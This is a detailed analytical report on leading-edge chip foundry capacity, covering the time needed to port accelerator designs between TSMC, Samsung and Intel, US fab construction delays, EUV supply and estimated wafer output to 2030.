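Demand for Samsung's foundry appears to be recovering. In August, *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle* (Wang, 2026) reported that its lines, long underused, could be close to full in the second half of 2026. Its price rises would have been hard to imagine two years ago. On the October call, Kang said that Samsung would win more than twice as many 2 nm projects this year as last year, and that high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, would bring in over half of the foundry's revenue in 2027. He expected demand at 8 nm and below to far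 exceed capacity that year (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동*).

Samsung says it won a 2 nm order from a large cloud company during the third quarter. That would be a contract, the second of the five commitment steps, but only Samsung has confirmed it, and it did not disclose the customer's name, the product or the volume. The customer may not be one of the five American hyperscalers, because large cloud companies in Asia also design chips. In December, Lee still described Amazon and Google as considering Samsung.

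On a sceptical reading, customers who couldn't get wafers from TSMC have filled Samsung's idle lines and would leave if they could. Most of the growth Samsung has reported is at 4 nm, a process it has had since 2021, and part of it comes from Samsung's own memory business. The number of projects is a poor guide to wafer volume, since a small test run and a product that fills a fab both count as one. The recovery in orders did not begin with the shortage. Financial News' *Samsung Electronics* (2025) reports that Samsung announced its largest-ever foundry orders in the third quarter of 2025, the quarter of the Tesla contract.

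Kang's forecast also suggests that the newest lines have spare capacity. He expected the use of advanced processes to improve greatly once the large customer's 2 nm product enters volume production in the second half of 2027, and there would be little room for improvement if the 2 nm lines were already full.

The sceptics have the stronger case for 2026. If Samsung's newest process were in real demand, the company would be gaining or at least holding share in the tightest market in years, and Qualcomm would probably have signed. The evidence for 2027 is less conclusive, because the cloud company's order won't show up in Samsung's sales for a year or more. A tape-out by that customer would be much stronger evidence of demand than another quarter of full 4 nm lines.

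If Samsung's managers are right about 2027, though, its 4 nm and 8 nm lines will be full, and it will lose its main selling point, spare capacity. The largest block of new 2 nm capacity will be at Taylor, where Samsung is aiming for about 50,000 wafers a month. Tesla's minimum order would take nearly a quarter of that. If Tesla orders several times the minimum, as Musk has suggested, it could take most of Taylor's output, and a hyperscaler that waits for AI5 to prove the process may find few wafers left.

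## How long does it take to move a chip design to another foundry?

The break-even example for a second foundry assumed 30 months between signing and the first deliveries, which is a fair middle figure for a new accelerator on a process with a finished design kit. Moving only the packaging may take less than a year, and starting on a process still in development may take five years. The wait depends on how much of the old design the company can keep and how many times it has to send wafers through a fab before the chip is right.

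### What carries over from the old design

The architecture and the logical design carry over almost unchanged. The company can also keep its software and most of the tests it wrote to check the logic.

Foundry-specific work begins with the standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform one simple operation or store one bit. Design software builds most of a chip from them. Nvidia's library has 2,500 to 3,000 cells, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. Cells drawn for TSMC don't work at Samsung or Intel, so a company changing foundries needs a new library. The software then has to translate the logic into the new cells, place them and wire them together.

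Timing is the hardest part to get right. In a chip that runs at 2 GHz, a signal has 500 picoseconds to travel from one storage cell to the next. The new process has different transistors and wires, so some signals that used to arrive on time now arrive late. Engineers can usually fix this with stronger cells or shorter wires. Sometimes they have to split one step of a calculation into two, which changes the logic and forces them to repeat some of the testing. If the logic stays the same, a program can prove that the new circuit does the same thing as the old one, so they can skip most of the checking a new chip needs.

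The power wiring layout and the memory arrays also have to change, and the arrays take up different areas at each foundry. Apple's A9 phone processor, which Samsung and TSMC both made in 2015, measured 96 mm² at Samsung and 104.5 mm² at TSMC, according to a teardown reported in AnandTech's *Apple's A9 SoC Is Dual Sourced From Samsung & TSMC*. The packaging often needs redoing too, because each foundry has its own assembly design kit, the packaging counterpart of a PDK. Semiconductor Engineering's *Intel Vs. Samsung Vs. TSMC* describes TSMC's kits and the accompanying reference designs.

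### The stages, and which can overlap

The durations below are for a large accelerator. Some come from the cases discussed after the table, and the rest are estimates based on how long wafer production and testing take.

| Stage | Months | What can run alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the PDK | 3–12 | Planning the new chip |
| Test chips | 4–9 | Studying the PDK, choosing licensed blocks |
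| Proving licensed blocks | None if already proven, otherwise 12–16 | Test chips, most of the layout |
| Layout, timing and power | 6–12 for a port | The end of block testing |
| Tape-out to first packaged chips | 5–8 | Software, on machines that imitate the chip |
| Each correction | 2–5 | Part of qualification |
| Qualification | 3–4 | Volume wafers, at the buyer's risk |
| Ramp to full output | 12–24 | Nothing that shortens it much |

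How long a customer studies a PDK depends mostly on how finished the kit is. The two prospective customers for Intel's 14A were working with an early version in January 2026, and no customer had publicly committed by December. TSMC said in January that customers now engage with it at least two to three years in advance.

Designers use test chips to learn things about a process that they can't learn from a PDK. In March 2025, Nvidia and Broadcom were both running test chips on Intel's 18A to see how the process behaved, according to Reuters' *Nvidia and Broadcom testing chips on Intel manufacturing process* (2025). These weren't complete designs, and such tests can last months. Nvidia had stopped by December. A test takes at least as long as the fab needs to make the wafer. By a common rule of thumb, that is one to one and a half days per mask layer, or 80 to 120 days for a process with about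 80 layers. Trying a second version of a circuit takes another three or four months.

Licensed blocks cause the least predictable delays. The most important one for an accelerator is the link to HBM. The current standard, HBM4, connects each memory stack through 2,048 data lines that each carry 8 billion bits a second, or about 2 terabytes a second in total. The circuits that drive those lines depend on exact voltages and transistor behaviour, so engineers have to redraw much of the block by hand and then test it with HBM on a manufactured chip. This takes perhaps six to nine months of design, four months in the fab and two or three months of measurement. Links between dies in the same package have the same problem, and if the dies come from different foundries, engineers also have to test the two ends together.

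Reuters reported that Intel had pushed back its 18A timeline for some outside customers by six months because these blocks were taking longer than expected to qualify. Qualifying a block includes a guarantee from its supplier that the block will work on the process. Small and mid-sized chip designers needed those guarantees, so they couldn't produce chips on 18A until mid-2026 at the earliest. A company with its own blocks, such as Nvidia, could have gone ahead sooner.

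Published figures for the design stage usually cover a chip designed from scratch. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives 1.5 to 2 years as typical, and HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years from concept to tape-out at the leading edge. A port should take less time because the logic is already designed and working.

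After tape-out, the foundry takes a few weeks to make masks and three or four months to process the wafers, and packaging takes several more weeks. Musk announced the tape-out of Tesla's AI5 chip in April 2026, and the press expected samples late in the year, six to eight months later. Design & Reuse's *Tesla-Samsung AI5 Chip Hits Tape-Out at Taylor Fab on 2nm Process* reports that TrendForce expects volume production for vehicles in mid to late 2027, 14 to 20 months after the announcement. If Samsung's version taped out only in July, as Nam reported, both waits are three months shorter.

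If the first chips have a fault, the repair time depends on whether new wiring can fix it. A fab builds the transistors before the wiring, so it can hold back some wafers once their transistors are finished and have them ready with new wiring in about two months. If the transistors themselves must change, the repair takes a complete run.

Qualification takes at least six weeks, because the usual reliability test runs for 1,000 hours on samples from three batches. The buyer can save time by ordering wafers in volume before the tests finish. In the earlier example, the buyer needs about 570 wafers a month at $25,000 each, so starting three months early puts about $43 million at risk. If the chips pass, the buyer gets an extra three months of supply, worth $600 million while the shortage lasts. Ordering early is profitable on average if the chance that the wafers are usable is above one in fifteen.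 The buyer doesn't have to risk any HBM, since it can wait for the test results before packaging the dies.

Wei said in January that a product takes another one to two years to ramp after the customer approves it. He probably meant the time to reach full output, and the first useful deliveries come earlier.

### When did the second design begin?

Past moves between foundries took longer than outsiders infer from product launch dates, because work on the layout for the second foundry began long before the chip made there launched.

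Apple's A9 is the clearest case of one company designing the same chip for two leading foundries at once. The iPhone 6s, which used it, went on sale in September 2015. A July 2013 report described a deal with Samsung for the chip, and that December MacRumors' *Samsung and TSMC to Share Production of Apple's 14-nm A9 Chips* (2013) relayed a report that Samsung had signed for 30% to 40% of production. Contract to launch therefore took at least 21 months, and perhaps 26. Samsung reportedly began making the chips in Texas around the end of 2014, while TSMC was in risk production on the version of its 16 nm process that the A9 needed, according to iClarified.

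Apple had to do almost all the physical work twice to make the A9 at both TSMC and Samsung. PC Perspective's *Apple Dual Sources A9 SoCs with TSMC and Samsung* (2015) lists separate cell libraries, layouts, masks, verification and yield fixes. It concluded that neither foundry had enough capacity for the volume Apple expected, which would make the A9 an early example of a shortage leading to a second source. Patterson's *Apple Seen Splitting 14/16nm Orders Among Foundries into 2016* (2015) surveyed six analysts, who thought Apple wanted pricing power instead and said it had also qualified GlobalFoundries as a third source. Adding GlobalFoundries probably required little extra design work, because it had licensed Samsung's 14 nm process and the two offered customers the same design kit. TSMC, Intel and Samsung have no such arrangement with each other today.

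Qualcomm's move looks much faster. It launched the Samsung-made Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 at the start of December 2021 and the TSMC-made 8+ Gen 1 on 20 May 2022, less than six months later. *Qualcomm Announces Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1* (Smith, 2022) describes the 8+ Gen 1 as essentially the 8 Gen 1 ported from one 4 nm process to another, with a new die and no new features. Phones using it were due in the third quarter.

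Qualcomm must have started the TSMC version before it saw how the Samsung version sold. Notebookcheck's *TSMC's 4 nm node reportedly working wonders* cited a leak from before the launch that put the TSMC version's yield above 70%, so TSMC had already finished a good number of wafers. To have chips ready in May 2022, TSMC must have started volume wafers by about January. Allowing time for first samples and a round of corrections, tape-out would have been in the spring or summer of 2021. Six months of layout before that would put the start around the beginning of 2021. The port therefore took about 16 months, and Qualcomm began it almost a year before the Samsung version reached customers.

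It was also an easy port by today's standards. Both processes used the same kind of transistor and supplied power from the front, the chip was small, and Qualcomm had made earlier flagship chips at TSMC. An accelerator, by contrast, has HBM links and much larger dies.

Nvidia changed foundries between generations, so it never had to port a finished gaming GPU. PC Gamer's *Nvidia confirms Samsung 8nm process* reported that Samsung made the 2020 gaming GPUs and TSMC made GA100, the data-centre GPU of the same generation, at 7 nm. Within weeks of the gaming launch, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Will Use TSMC for Ampere 8nm Successor in 2021 (Rumor)* relayed rumours that the next generation would go to TSMC. About a year before those GPUs went on sale in October 2022, TweakTown's *NVIDIA Ada Lovelace GPU* described the design as approaching tape-out.

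Rumours suggest that Nvidia chose TSMC at least two years before launch. The change probably added little to the schedule, because a new generation needs a new layout anyway and Nvidia's engineers had kept working with TSMC on GA100.

Other companies have also switched foundries when they designed a new chip. Google's first Tensor phone chip from TSMC taped out more than a year before its expected launch, according to a news item copied on SemiWiki. Three South Korean designers of AI chips, DeepX, FuriosaAI and Mobilint, reportedly chose TSMC for their next generation while Samsung kept making their older chips (Tom's Hardware, *Samsung's foundry customers reportedly flock to TSMC*). A hyperscaler that does this avoids paying for two versions of one chip, but it has to choose the foundry before layout starts. If it decides later, it has to port the chip or wait for the next generation.

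### Three lead times

| What the buyer moves | Months from contract to first volume deliveries | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging only | 9–24 | New substrates and trial assemblies, or a new tape-out if the die has to change |
| A new chip on a mature PDK | 22–44 | Design, then at least two passes through the fab |
| A new chip on an unfinished PDK | 36–60 | The final PDK, the licensed blocks that depend on it, and the foundry's yield |

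The range for moving only the packaging is the least certain because no company has published a full timeline. Engineers need three or four months to design a new package, the supplier needs two or three to make the substrates, and the packager needs one or two to assemble samples. The buyer then spends about three months testing the samples, including heating and cooling them hundreds of times to see whether the joints crack. The total is 9 to 12 months.

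The move takes longer if the die doesn't suit the new package. Intel's EMIB needs fine contacts above each silicon bridge and coarser ones elsewhere, whereas a die designed for the most common form of CoWoS has fine contacts all over. If only the contacts change, the foundry can alter just the last few layers of the die. If the HBM links have to move along the die's edge, the buyer needs a new tape-out, and the move takes most of the 24-month maximum. Intel says EMIB-T, which passes power vertically through the bridges, makes it easier to bring in designs meant for other packages. Choosing EMIB for a chip that is still being designed may add almost no time, because the chip needs a new package anyway.

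The low end for a mature PDK comes from OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, which OpenAI says took nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, which puts the tape-out in autumn 2025. OpenAI was testing the chip by June 2026 and planned to use it for customers' queries later that year, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Planned use would come about 13 months after tape-out, which is about 22 months after design began and about 30 months after the first hires.

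The high end of the range is 44 months, which assumes two years of design and then 20 months to reach volume, the longest estimate for Tesla's AI5. Porting a finished chip should take close to the low end if the blocks are ready. Intel's 18A-P has had a final PDK for a year, but its fab has made little for outside customers, so a first customer should allow for an extra correction and plan on the upper half of the range.

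The best source on how long a move takes with an unfinished PDK is Wei's reply in January to a question about competition from Intel. He said that a company needs two or three years to learn to use an advanced technology fully before it can design its product, and that the ramp takes another one to two years after approval. That adds up to three to five years, not counting the design itself. Wei had an obvious reason to make switching sound slow, and his figures are too long for a process that many companies already use, but they fit 14A better. Customers had an early 14A kit in January 2026. Even if mass production starts in the second half of 2028, as KeyBanc forecasts, that would be 30 to 35 months later, and outside customers would probably come after Intel's own products.

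Delays also add up when the process is unfinished. If the PDK is late, the suppliers can't finish their blocks, and the customer can't finish its layout. A customer can start early and revise, but it has to redo some of the work each time the design rules change.

### What could shorten the wait

One slow step, moving the cell library to a new process, used to take eight Nvidia engineers about ten months. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, says an AI system called NB-Cell now does it overnight on a single GPU. Companies that get their cells from foundries or other suppliers would save less time than those that draw their own.

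Jalapeño is weaker evidence of the effect of AI tools. OpenAI used its own models to speed up parts of the design, but it also worked with Broadcom, which reuses blocks across its customers' chips. It also chose TSMC's 3 nm process (confirmed by TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*), on which many companies had already debugged their chips. OpenAI has not said how long the work would have taken without its models.

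Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens now all sell AI agents for chip design, though the agents still rely on older programs to judge the results (Downing, 2026, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*). Synopsys planned to make a set of seven agents generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). OpenAI and Synopsys are also building a model to operate design tools (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*). These tools are so new that a chip whose design started with any of them would not yet have reached tape-out, so their effect on lead times won't be visible until 2027.

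How much faster design would help depends on what else the buyer is waiting for. Let $D$ be the time for layout, $B$ the time to prove the licensed blocks, $M$ the time from tape-out to first chips, $k$ the number of corrections, $R$ the time for each, $Q$ the time for qualification and $V$ the time to make and package the first volume wafers. Layout and block testing can overlap, so the lead time for a port is roughly

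$$L = \max(D, B) + M + kR + Q + V$$

Suppose layout takes 10 months, the blocks 6, first chips 5, one correction 4, qualification 3 and the first volume wafers 5.

| Change to the example | Lead time in months |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Layout takes half as long | 23 |
| Layout takes no time at all | 23 |
| Layout takes half as long and the blocks are already proven | 22 |
| The HBM link is unproven and takes 16 months | 33 |
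| No correction needed | 23 |
| Two corrections | 31 |
| Volume wafers start when qualification starts | 24 |

Even if layout were instant, the buyer would still wait 23 months for the blocks. If the blocks were also ready, it would still spend 17 months on wafers and tests after tape-out. Faster software doesn't shorten a 1,000-hour reliability test or the time a wafer spends in a fab.

AI tools could also save time by catching faults before tape-out. Avoiding one correction saves four months in this example, the same as an instant layout. Dally calls verification, the work of checking that a design does what it should, the "really long pole", and Nvidia wants AI to prove designs correct more quickly. Better verification would help a new chip more than a port, which inherits much of its checking from the original. Many faults in a port are also electrical rather than logical. The chip runs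 too slowly or draws too much power because the PDK's models were slightly wrong, and a proof based on those models would not catch that.

Design partners can shorten the wait by having blocks ready on several processes. Socionext plans to develop chips on Intel's 18A-P, starting with a compute chiplet, according to Design & Reuse's *Socionext Broadens SoC Roadmap with Intel 18A-P Process Technology*. That is a sensible first product because a compute die consists mostly of repeated cores and memory arrays and may need only one kind of licensed link, to the die beside it. The die that connects to HBM and to devices outside the package can stay at TSMC, where its blocks already work.

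Socionext has designed chips this way using only TSMC's processes. Nenni (2025) reports in *TSMC based 3D Chips* that Socionext taped out two multi-die designs within seven months, and describes pairing compute dies on TSMC's 3 nm process with connection dies on 5 nm. Seven months is the period that included both tape-outs, not the time either project took. Splitting the dies between two foundries would also require testing the link between the dies and deciding who pays when a finished package fails.

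Design tools are less of an obstacle at Intel than they were. Cadence's design flows, the sequences of programs that take a chip from logic to layout, are certified for both 18A-P and 14A, according to Design & Reuse's *Cadence certifies AI-driven reference flows for Intel 18A-P and Intel 14A*. Certification means the tools follow Intel's rules, but a customer still needs proven HBM links.

A hyperscaler that isn't ready to choose a foundry for its whole chip could therefore pay a supplier now to prove an HBM link on 18A-P or Samsung's 2 nm process, if none exists. In the example, having the link ready when the contract is signed, instead of starting it afterward, would shorten the wait by six months.

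## How long does it take a new fab to reach volume, and how much could it add?

A buyer that spends 30 months getting a chip ready for Intel or Samsung also needs the foundry to have wafers available when the chip is done. Most of the wafers for 2029 will have to come from fabs that already exist or are well under construction. TSMC's first Arizona fab and Intel's newest one there each took about four and a half years from announcement to production, and other US sites are taking much longer.

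### From a site to working wafers

TSMC's C.C. Wei told analysts this spring that, as a rule of thumb, a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, with "no shortcuts" (quoted by SemiWiki). The table splits that time into stages, with estimated durations for a large leading-edge fab in the United States, based mostly on the sites discussed below.

| Stage | Months | What takes the time |
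|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | 6–12 | Environmental reviews, utilities, drawings |
| Shell and cleanroom | 15–24 | Foundations, steel, air filtering, vibration control |
| First tools to trial wafers | 8–12 | Moving in, connecting and calibrating the tools |
| Trial wafers to first volume | 8–14 | Matching the process, qualifying products |
| Ramp to full capacity | 12–24 | More tools, better yield |

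In the United States, a company must pass state, local and federal reviews before it can start building a fab, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. Fabs also need separate permits for many of the chemicals and gases they use. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that builds fabs, estimates that a large one costs more than $20 billion, including $4 billion to $6 billion for the facility itself, according to Semiconductor Digest. Most of the rest goes to about 2,000 machines, each of which needs about 50 connections for power, water, gases and exhaust.

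*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) provides the best comparison between countries. It covers about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 682 days to go from the start of construction to production. The average was 584 days in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the Americas. The US average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. These figures leave out permitting, and many of the fabs were smaller and simpler than a 2 nm fab, so they probably underestimate how long a new 2 nm fab would take.

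Blaschitz's figures start earlier than VerWey's, at permitting and design, and end when the fab can start making wafers. He gives 38 months for the United States, 34 for Europe, and about 20 for one very large fab in Taiwan. VerWey's 918 days are about 30 months, eight fewer than Blaschitz's US figure, and design and permits should take about that long.

Permits explain only part of why fabs take longer to build in the US than in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* also mentions that American crews don't build around the clock. Blaschitz thinks experience matters most. He says that drawings in Taiwan leave out half the detail in Western ones because the crews do this work every day and don't need it. If he is right, US building times should fall as the same crews move from one Arizona fab to the next.

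### The queue for EUV machines

A foundry can order most tools while it builds the fab, but the wait for EUV lithography machines may now be longer than construction. ASML can make about 65 standard EUV machines a year. It plans to reach 85 in 2027 and may reach 110 in 2028, according to Morningstar's *ASML Earnings*.

In July, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that customers had booked nearly all of the expanded EUV capacity through 2027, as Euronext reported. By October, the company expected its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, and some customers were asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Niederste-Berg reported in *Neue Bestellungen erst ab 2029*, on the German site Hardwareluxx, that EUV machines were sold out through 2028 and that new orders would have to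 wait until 2029. ASML's own wording is milder, and the company is looking for ways to build more than planned in 2028.

A foundry that orders its first extra machine this month should expect to get it in 2029. A fab needs about two years to go from its first machines to volume production, so the wafers would arrive around 2031. Until then, the capacity that Intel and Samsung can offer depends mostly on machines they ordered some time ago. Samsung can also move machines from memory to logic, but it would then make less of its very profitable memory.

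Suppose a 2 nm wafer needs 22 EUV exposures, and an EUV machine handles 120 wafers an hour in practice and runs three quarters of the time. One machine then supports about 3,000 wafer starts a month. By this rough estimate, Samsung's Taylor fab would need about 17 machines to reach its goal of 50,000 wafers a month, and a 40,000-wafer Intel fab would need 14. Together they would need more than a third of the EUV machines ASML plans to make in 2027, and TSMC and the memory makers want those machines too.

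ASML also sells upgrades that let installed machines print more wafers an hour. They don't require a new building, and they help most where many machines are already running, so TSMC gains more from them than Intel or Samsung does.

### Why the American sites ran late

The table includes Rapidus, which the Japanese government and private partners set up to make 2 nm chips. Some dates come from company announcements, and the date for Fab 52's first tools is inferred from the trial wafers it ran in early 2025.

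| Site | Announced | Construction began | First tools | Volume, as first planned | Volume, reached or now expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | May 2020 | Apr 2021 | Dec 2022 | 2024 | Late 2024 |
| Intel Fab 52, Arizona | Mar 2021 | Sept 2021 | 2024 | 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Intel Fab 62, Arizona | Mar 2021 | Sept 2021 | Oct 2026 | 2024 | Late 2028 |
| Samsung Taylor, first fab | Nov 2021 | 2022 | Apr 2026 | Late 2024 | Second half of 2027 |
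| Intel Ohio, first fab | Jan 2022 | Sept 2022 | None yet | 2025 | 2030–31 |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | Feb 2023 | Sept 2023 | Dec 2024 | 2027 | 2027 |

**TSMC Arizona** had customers and a proven process, but in July 2023 the company said it didn't have enough skilled workers to install tools and postponed production to 2025. It sent technicians from Taiwan, which local building unions opposed until the two sides reached an agreement that December. Wei later said each permitting step took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. The fab started commercial production in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan, so it recovered most of the delay.

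TSMC delayed its second Arizona fab for a different reason. It first planned the fab for 2026, then in January 2024 moved it to 2027 or 2028 and said the choice of process depended partly on how much the US government would pay. Production of 3 nm chips there is now scheduled for the second half of 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026).

Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona was late because its process was late. When Intel broke ground in 2021, it expected its new Arizona fabs to be running in 2024 and named 20A as one of the processes they would use. It then cancelled 20A and had trouble with 18A yields. Intel announced in October 2025 that the fab was fully operational, according to Zuhair's *Intel Becomes the First to Produce the World's Most Advanced Chips*. For an outside customer, this is only a limited good sign for 14A, because Intel has shown that it can equip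 a fab but has less of a record of having the process ready on time.

Samsung's Taylor plant is the clearest case of a fab without customers. Samsung announced it for 4 nm, couldn't find enough customers to fill it, and switched to 2 nm, which required different tools. As the project shrank, the US government cut its award from as much as $6.4 billion to at most $4.745 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Equipment began arriving nine months after Tesla signed on as a customer.

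Farooqui and CNews reported an early start at Taylor in September, but it may have involved only the first few tools. Wang (2026), in *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December*, says trial runs across the fab may begin in mid or late December, while Samsung is still installing and testing equipment. Samsung plans commercial production for 2027.

**Intel's Ohio site** was delayed first over subsidies and then over money and customers. In June 2022, Intel postponed the ground-breaking ceremony because Congress hadn't yet funded the CHIPS Act. According to ENR, Intel moved the first fab's opening to 2030 or 2031 in February 2025, and that July Tan slowed construction further to match demand but said Intel could speed up again if customers needed it. WYSU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026) quotes the local mayor saying that Intel had been open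 about needing customers to keep the project moving at a good pace.

Hess (2026), in *Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction*, reports that Intel is paying bonuses for overtime. The aim is to finish the complex by 2031, so the bonuses seem intended to keep the existing schedule rather than shorten it.

**Rapidus** was still aiming to start production in 2027 as of early 2026. Unusually, the Japanese state has paid for most of the project without insisting on large orders first. Intel and Samsung would both have been ready earlier on those terms. The risk for Rapidus is that it will later have a working fab but too few orders to fill it.

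A delay caused by a lack of customers is harder to fix than one caused by labour or permits. TSMC could send more technicians, but Samsung had to wait for a customer to trust a process that no one could yet test in its new fab.

### A finished shell and a bare site

Intel's Fab 62 in Arizona, next to Fab 52, is scheduled to take about two years to go from first tools to volume production. Intel finished the shell some time ago. It started installing production tools in October, and mass production is due by late 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about as long, and Samsung's Taylor fab should take 15 to 20 months if Samsung keeps its dates.

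In Ohio, by contrast, workers had just put up a major roof truss that month, as EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel's Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* reports. If Intel abandoned its caution, finished the first building in 18 months and then equipped it as fast as Fab 62, volume production would start in mid-2030. That is hardly earlier than Intel's current schedule, so a rush of orders now would do little to bring Ohio forward. If the shortage ends in 2029 or 2030, as investors expect, the site would reach volume too late to relieve it.

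A shell is therefore a cheap way to prepare for a shortage. Building one accounts for roughly a quarter of a fab's cost and, by the stage estimates above, about two years of its schedule. A foundry that isn't sure of its customers can spend $5 billion on a shell and commit the other $15 billion when orders come. If they don't come, it loses the interest and some upkeep. Intel has spent more than $5 billion of a planned $28 billion in Ohio, according to WYSU, and still doesn't have a building where tools could be installed.

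The advantage disappears if the foundry hasn't ordered the tools. Tim Bubb, a county commissioner, told WYSU that chipmaking equipment has a lead time of about two years and that, as far as he knew, Intel hadn't ordered any for Ohio. He isn't an Intel source, but the lead time he gives agrees with Intel's statements about ordering in 2026 for 2028. In July, Intel said it was speeding up its cleanroom construction and that the vast majority of its 2027 spending would be in the United States. Most of that money probably goes to Arizona, where tools can start producing soonest.

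Samsung is also preparing a second fab in Taylor, Texas, where the mayor says the foundations are largely done (Farooqui 2026, *Samsung racing ahead to complete work on its second Texas chip factory*). Based on the durations above, that fab could reach volume in about 2030 if Samsung doesn't stop work again.

TSMC does this on a larger scale. According to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, it announced the Tainan fab due in the first half of 2027 only this April. Nobody builds and equips a fab in about a year, so TSMC must have had the building well advanced and decided late which process to put in it. With nearly 20 fabs under construction, TSMC can do that often, which is one reason the shortage may end before a challenger's new fab opens.

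### How yield rises with wafers

After a fab starts production, its engineers still have to improve yield. They do this by finding out what makes dies fail and removing the causes one by one, and they need wafers for both steps.

To test a change to one process step, such as a new cleaning recipe, engineers run some wafers with the old recipe and some with the new one and compare the yields. If yields vary by about 5 percentage points from wafer to wafer for unrelated reasons, and the new recipe adds 1 point, they need about 200 wafers of each kind to detect the difference with reasonable confidence. Those 400 wafers are 1% of a month's output at a fab running 40,000 a month and 13% at one running 3,000. A process has hundreds of steps, and the higher-volume fab can test many more changes a year. Rare defects are an even bigger problem at low volume, because engineers may not see enough of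 them to recognise a pattern.

A simple learning curve puts numbers on this. If the defect density is $D_1$ after the first $n_1$ wafers, and each doubling of the total removes 20% of the remaining defects, then after $n$ wafers it is

$$D(n) = D_1 \left(\frac{n}{n_1}\right)^{-0.32}$$

The table starts at 0.6 defects per square centimetre after 10,000 wafers, close to what press reports imply for Samsung's 2 nm line, and shows how long two fabs would take to reach each later stage. The 20% is an assumption. The yield column is for the 8 cm² accelerator die with spare cores.

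| Total wafers run | Defects per cm² | Accelerator die yield | Months at 20,000 a month | Months at 3,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 0.48 | 38% | 0.5 | 3 |
| 40,000 | 0.38 | 46% | 1.5 | 10 |
| 80,000 | 0.31 | 54% | 3.5 | 23 |
| 160,000 | 0.25 | 61% | 7.5 | 50 |
| 320,000 | 0.20 | 67% | 15.5 | 103 |

The busy fab passes 60% in about eight months and the quiet one in about four years. In practice the gap is smaller. Engineers can't learn from a wafer until it has spent three or four months in the fab, so the busy fab's first two or three doublings would take longer than the table suggests. Engineers at a quiet fab can also inspect each wafer more closely. Rapidus plans to process wafers one at a time instead of in batches to get more data from each.

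A fab with few orders has few wafers to learn from, so its yield stays low, which puts off customers. Making their own chips helps Intel and Samsung, and Tesla's order will give Samsung's Taylor fab far more practice than Exynos phone chips could. Making small dies teaches a foundry most of what it needs to know about stray particles, but less about problems that show up mainly in large accelerators, such as uneven heat or voltage drops across the die.

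A new fab can also use much of what the company learned running the same process elsewhere. TSMC copied a mature process into Arizona, and Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that early yields there were about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. Samsung's Taylor fab won't start with such good yields, because it is getting a third version of a process whose first version still yields poorly in Korea.

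### How many wafers could Intel and Samsung offer?

None of the three companies publishes its leading-edge capacity, so these estimates rest on stated assumptions and could easily be wrong by half. They are in wafer starts per month, averaged over the year.

TSMC took in $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and N3 made up 30% of its wafer revenue. If wafers bring in 85% of sales and an N3 wafer sells for $23,000, TSMC was delivering about 150,000 N3 wafers a month, or fewer if prices have risen since that price was estimated. Adding N2, which was still ramping, gives roughly 200,000 wafers a month for 2026 as a whole. The estimate assumes that this output grows by 35% a year until 2028, as in the earlier shortage calculation, and by 20% a year after that.

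Intel's Fab 52 has a planned capacity of 10,000 wafers a week, or somewhat over 40,000 a month, according to press tours in late 2025. Intel's own chips should take almost all of that in 2027. If the unnamed 18A-P customer is Apple and starts with a basic laptop chip in the middle of the year, it might use an average of 3,000 wafers a month. For 2028, a quarter of the fab's capacity, or about 10,000 wafers a month, seems a generous guess for outside customers, since the next Xeon will be in volume production and Fab 62 won't help before the end of the year. By 2030 Intel could have two such fabs running, with a negligible addition from Ohio. If outside customers got a third of the total, they would have about 25,000 wafers a month.

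Samsung's 2 nm lines in Korea are small. Counterpoint forecast in 2025 that they would reach 21,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and Samsung's own phone chips will use many of those. The estimate assumes outside customers get 3,000 wafers a month from Korea in 2027. It also assumes 25,000 a month at Taylor in 2028 and the full 50,000 in 2030, with Tesla taking half in both years. That would leave other customers about 15,000 a month in 2028 and 30,000 in 2030, including a little from Korea.

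If a wafer has 64 candidate dies, the yield is 50% and each accelerator uses two dies, one wafer makes 16 accelerators, and 20,000 wafers a month would make 320,000 accelerators a month.

| Wafer starts per month | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, N3 and newer | 270,000 | 365,000 | 525,000 |
| Intel, for outside customers | 3,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Samsung 2 nm, for outside customers other than Tesla | 3,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
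| Intel and Samsung together | 6,000 | 25,000 | 55,000 |
| As a share of TSMC | 2% | 7% | 10% |
| Accelerators a month, if every wafer went to them | 96,000 | 400,000 | 880,000 |

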